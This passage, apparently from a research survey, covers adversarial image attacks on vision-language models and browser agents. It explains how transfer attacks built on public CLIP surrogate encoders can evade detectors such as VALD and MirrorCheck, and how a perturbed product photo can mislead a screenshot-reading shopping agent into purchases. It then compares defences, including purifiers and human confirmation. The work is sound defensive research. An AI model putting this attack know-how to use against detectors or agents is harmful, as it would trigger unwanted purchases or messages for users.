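The evidence on detection is mixed. VALD, which compares the model's answers across altered copies of an image, did well against M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2. But the JPEG and cropping results above suggest that stronger transfer attacks would produce the same false answer on more of the copies, making them harder for VALD to detect. MirrorCheck failed against one transfer attack when it relied on a single CLIP encoder. An attacker who uses public encoders as surrogates may fool any detector built on one of them, so a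 detector should use encoders unlike the common surrogates.

### Agents that read screenshots

An agent that operates a web browser often reads the page as a screenshot, so one misread image can lead it to buy something or send a message. The attacker usually controls only part of the screen, such as a product photo, and the agent's software may rescale the rest, which makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. In Paredes La Torre's shopping test, perturbations computed only on public CLIP encoders spoiled many of LLaVA's purchases but far fewer of Qwen2.5-VL's.

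Lin and colleagues report the most informative defence results for such pages. Their strongest purifier held up far better than JPEG compression against an attacker with full access to the model and the defence. An attacker limited to substitute models should find the purifier at least as hard to beat, because an attacker with full access can run every transfer attack too. The results on commercial models give little reason to expect JPEG compression to do better against transfer attacks. Trail of Bits advises requiring a person to confirm purchases and outgoing messages. This safeguard does not depend on recognising the perturbation, provided that the person sees the actual product or recipient and not only the agent's description.
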